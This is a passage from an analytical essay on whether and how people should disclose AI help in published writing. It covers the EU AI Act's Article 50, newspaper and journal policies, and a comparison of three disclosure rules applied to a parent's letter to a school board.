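Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty is scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

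The rule's main exception covers most ghostwriting. Text needs no disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that edits a guest's AI-drafted article and takes responsibility for it doesn't have to label it. A politician who reads an AI-drafted statement before posting it on her own website could probably claim the exception too.

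This exception combines parts of the endorsement and answerability accounts, since it requires someone to review the text and someone to answer for it. Neither has to be the named author. An editor could review an article that its named author, an executive, has never read. Röttger and colleagues found that even people who review AI drafts of their own opinions leave most of the exaggeration in. The exception makes clear whom to hold responsible for a text, but it doesn't ensure that the text represents its named author accurately.

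Article 50 doesn't cover the mother's letter, even if she doesn't read it before sending it. Its disclosure duties don't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional activity, and a letter to a school board isn't normally published.

### Newspapers' rules for outside contributors

After the dispute over Stanley Druckenmiller's article, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted 24 US newspapers. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of the editors who responded would accept AI-written opinion articles. PJ Media's *AI Can Write the Manual. Should It Write the Column?* (2026) reports that several papers explicitly prohibit them and quotes Matthew Fleischer of the *San Francisco Chronicle*: "Our audience is paying for the words and thoughts of human beings." The papers that didn't respond may have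 looser rules, since their editors may have been less willing to reply during the controversy.

Most of these papers forbid AI writing instead of asking for a label, but they differ in what they forbid. The American Conservative, a political magazine, refuses all AI-generated prose because it holds that a writer can take responsibility for an article only by writing all of it. The table compares its rule with four others. The information on the *Post* comes from Albergotti, and the information on the two New York outlets comes from Farmington Voice. The information on the *Journal* comes from a column by Paul Gigot, quoted in Roush (2026), *Much ado about artificial intelligence*.

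| Publication | Rule on AI in guest articles | Known check |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | Writers must confirm that AI neither created nor manipulated the submission | The writer's word |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | Allowed if the argument is the writer's own | The editors' knowledge of the writer |
| *Times Union* | Allowed for editing and proofreading | Process under review |
| *City & State* | The AI use that reporters found broke its policies | Detector screening of all future opinion articles |
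| The American Conservative | No AI-generated prose | Editors' judgment and detectors |

The *Post*'s rule is so broad that using an ordinary grammar checker might break it. A writer who considers help like Santiago Schnell's normal editing might give the required confirmation in good faith.

The *Journal* is much stricter with its own opinion staff, who may not use AI to draft columns or editorials. Gigot says guests are treated differently because they aren't professional writers and readers want their expertise. He suspects that human staff helped Druckenmiller with his earlier articles. He also argued in the column that the *Journal* didn't need to disclose the use of AI.

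### Scholarly publishing

Research journals usually permit AI help but require authors to report it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to disclose AI-assisted writing when they submit a paper. It doesn't allow a chatbot to be an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, takes the same position on both points.

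Medical journals had a similar policy on human ghostwriters long before chatbots. Someone who only helps with the writing doesn't qualify as an author, and the editors' guidelines recommend acknowledging that help instead. The policy exists partly because drug companies have paid writers to draft favourable papers for doctors to sign. A disclosure rule can therefore cover both human and machine ghostwriters, as it does in scholarly publishing.

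Some publishers exempt minor AI edits from disclosure. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, doesn't require authors to declare AI copy editing of text they wrote themselves, including corrections to grammar, spelling and tone. Including tone is risky because changing "may reduce" to "reduces" could look like an improvement in tone, but it strengthens a scientific claim.

### Email and social posts

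No general rule requires people to disclose AI help in private emails and letters, or in most personal social media posts. An employer, school or professional body may have its own policy, and laws against fraud still apply. The big platforms' labelling rules mostly cover realistic images, audio and video. Article 50 of the EU AI Act could apply to a company's or politician's posts on public matters, though a quick review before posting would probably exempt them.

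In the United States, a general duty to disclose might also be unconstitutional. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a proposed school tax. The Court treated an author's decision to stay anonymous as part of the freedom of speech. A law that made a parent reveal who or what had drafted her letter to a school board would raise a similar question, although hiding a chatbot's role is different from hiding one's name.

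### The argument for telling readers

Readers use a text to learn its writer's position and to judge her effort, knowledge and sincerity. If the board doesn't know that a chatbot drafted the mother's letter, it may give the letter too much weight.

The American Conservative argues that writers who let a model write background paragraphs lose a chance to discover mistakes. Its editors have found that checking facts for a routine background paragraph can change the premise of a whole article. The magazine therefore treats a byline as an assertion that the writer has thought the article through.

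Opponents can reply that people also think without writing. Druckenmiller had decades of experience with financial markets before he asked a model for a draft, and a parent may have argued about phones with her son every night for a year. Writing is good evidence of thought, but a person can do either without the other.

A label could also warn readers about factual errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain made-up claims. Outlets that publish AI text may also check their articles less, which could explain part of the difference. Readers would still benefit from knowing which articles to be careful with, but only five of 100 AI-flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed AI use.

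### Objections to a general duty

Gigot and others start from the fact that human ghostwriters usually go uncredited. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, applies the case against disclosure specifically to opinion articles by outsiders. He thinks readers roughly understand that officials and chief executives don't write these articles, so disclosing AI help seems less necessary. He puts the responsibility on editors, who he says should know who or what did the writing.

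In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Dan Kennedy accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, that an executive's opinion article should have to disclose both ghostwriters and AI. Disclosure would weaken the article's argument, and he thinks it should if the executive couldn't be bothered to write it. That is fair when the article relies on its author's personal authority, but having someone else write down an argument about bond yields doesn't make it less sound.

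Tofel's point about expectations also applies only to prominent people, at least until AI drafting is so common that school boards assume parents use it too.

Another objection is that writing tools differ only by degree. Tofel asks why a newspaper should forbid a professor from using AI to condense his own work when Microsoft Word has long suggested changes to people's sentences. He also finds no clear line between a spell-checker and a machine that does a first copy edit. A supporter of disclosure can answer that many useful rules have borderline cases, and that fixing a misspelling is clearly different from composing a page.

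Disclosure rules based on the amount of AI text work less well for opinions, because they would miss an edit as small as a single word, such as "must". A rule based on how the edit changed the writer's position would catch it, but only if the writer noticed the change.

Labels also penalise writers who disclose their use of AI, since readers tend to trust them less after learning of it. Supporters reply that requiring everyone to disclose would remove the advantage of staying silent, but this is true only if most people obey the rule. If they don't, the rule makes the problem worse, because it gives honest writers another reason to disclose while the rest keep the advantage of staying silent.

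Compliance depends on enforcement, which often relies on detectors that can make mistakes and can't show whose opinion a text states. But editors enforced rules against plagiarism before they had software to find it. A writer's signed confirmation gives an editor grounds to act when other evidence appears, such as an admission or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. New York's bill would also let the attorney general issue subpoenas, which could produce drafts and chat records. These are much better evidence than a detector's score, but newsrooms have good reasons to keep such material from the government. The harm to the press from enforcing the label could therefore outweigh the label's benefit.

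### What readers rely on in six kinds of writing

A colleague who receives a routine work email mostly needs its facts to be right and the sender to stand by them. If the email says a delivery will arrive on Thursday, it makes no difference who chose the words. But if the sender had a chatbot summarise a contract she hasn't read, she needs to say something, because her colleague will assume she has read it. "I haven't checked this against the contract" is more useful than "Written with AI".

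A condolence letter matters to its reader almost entirely because of the attention the sender gave it. If the sender gave the loss no thought, hiding the use of a chatbot deceives the reader, and disclosing it takes away most of the letter's value. But a person who finds it hard to write might spend an hour with a chatbot deciding which memory of the dead man to include. A standard label would make her letter look as careless as the first. Most people could avoid the problem by writing two plain sentences of their own.

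People read opinion articles for an argument and often for the author's judgment. If a banker writes that a bond sale will fail, readers give weight to her experience. They need to know if that prediction came from a model, but it matters less to them if a model shortened her paragraphs. Publications whose readers pay partly for the writers' style have a reason to be stricter, as the *Journal* is with its own columnists.

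Voters use a legislator's speech to learn where she stands and to hold her to it. Kennedy would allow uncredited speechwriting because the speaker has to deliver the text, and so will probably engage with it more than an executive does with an article. Bill Oliver's speech shows that a speaker can deliver a text with little engagement. Still, reading out a notice at the start of every speech would be tedious, and the notice would soon mean nothing. Members could instead publish a statement of how their offices prepare speeches, covering both aides and AI, and personally answer questions about what the speeches say.

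A teacher who assigns an essay already knows the subject and may not care what position the student takes. The essay is evidence of whether the student can find reasons, organise them and put them into words. AI help with any of these can spoil the evidence, and in a language course even corrected grammar matters. Disclosure is necessary but doesn't solve the problem, because if a chatbot wrote the essay, the teacher has nothing to grade even when the student says so.

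A public agency that asks for comments on a proposed rule is looking for facts and arguments it has missed. In the United States, these comments aren't votes, and the agency has to consider a good point no matter who drafted it. But officials also learn from many people reporting the same experience independently. They could recognise a campaign's form letter by its identical wording. A model can now write the same argument in 200 people's voices, which hides the common source. The agency therefore has more reason to ask where a commenter's arguments came from than who wrote the text.

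An AI label wouldn't stop the worst abuse of public comments, which is using people's names without permission. New York's attorney general found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2017 on internet regulation were fake. Many used the names of real people without their consent.

### Three possible rules

A rule could require people to disclose any use of AI, only AI-supplied wording, or only positions and reasons that came from AI. The table applies each of these rules to four versions of the mother's letter.

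| Version of the letter | Any use | AI wording | AI position or reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes it and a chatbot fixes the spelling | Disclose | Nothing to disclose | Nothing to disclose |
| A chatbot drafts it, and she corrects the position and cuts reasons that aren't hers | Disclose | Disclose | Nothing to disclose |
| She signs the first draft unread, with "must" and no medical exception | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, but she doesn't know it |
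| A chatbot suggests an argument about bullying, and she writes every word herself | Disclose | Nothing to disclose | Disclose |

A rule that requires disclosing any AI use is the easiest to state, and nobody has to judge how much help is too much. But it would put the same label on the first letter and the third. As AI features spread through ordinary writing software, nearly every letter would carry that label, and the board would learn to ignore it.

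The wording rule is close to the test in New York's bill and to what a detector estimates, so it is the only one of the three that an outsider can partly check from the text. It suits student essays and publications that promise human prose. For the school board, though, it wrongly requires a label on the corrected letter, in which every opinion is the mother's, and wrongly exempts the letter whose main argument came from a chatbot. It would also make a parent who wrote in Spanish disclose that a model had translated her letter, even if the translation were perfect.

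The third rule comes closest to what the board needs. Under it, the mother might write, "A chatbot suggested the point about bullying, and I haven't seen it at our school." The board could then give that point less weight and still rely on what she says about her son. The same rule could apply to an argument from a campaign group or a human ghostwriter, so AI wouldn't be a special case.

Its boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. If she asked her son's teacher about bullying and learned that phones had caused several incidents, she would have her own reason for the argument. A board trying to count independent observations might still like to know why she asked. But people couldn't follow a rule that required them to report where every idea came from, since they rarely remember. Disclosing the reasons she took from the model and hasn't tested would be enough.

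The unread letter is a harder problem because the mother can't disclose that the model made her position firmer unless she has compared the draft with her notes. If she has, she can change "must" back and have nothing to disclose. So the rule would work mostly by getting people to check their drafts, and it would do nothing about those who don't. If the mother doesn't check hers, the board at least gets a warning under the wording rule, as long as she obeys it.

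No official could enforce the third rule without knowing what the user thought before she opened the chatbot. That makes it unsuitable as a law, but people already follow similar customs, such as saying "a friend pointed out to me" before repeating someone else's argument. A board member who doubts that the argument about bullying is the user's own can ask her what she has seen at the school.
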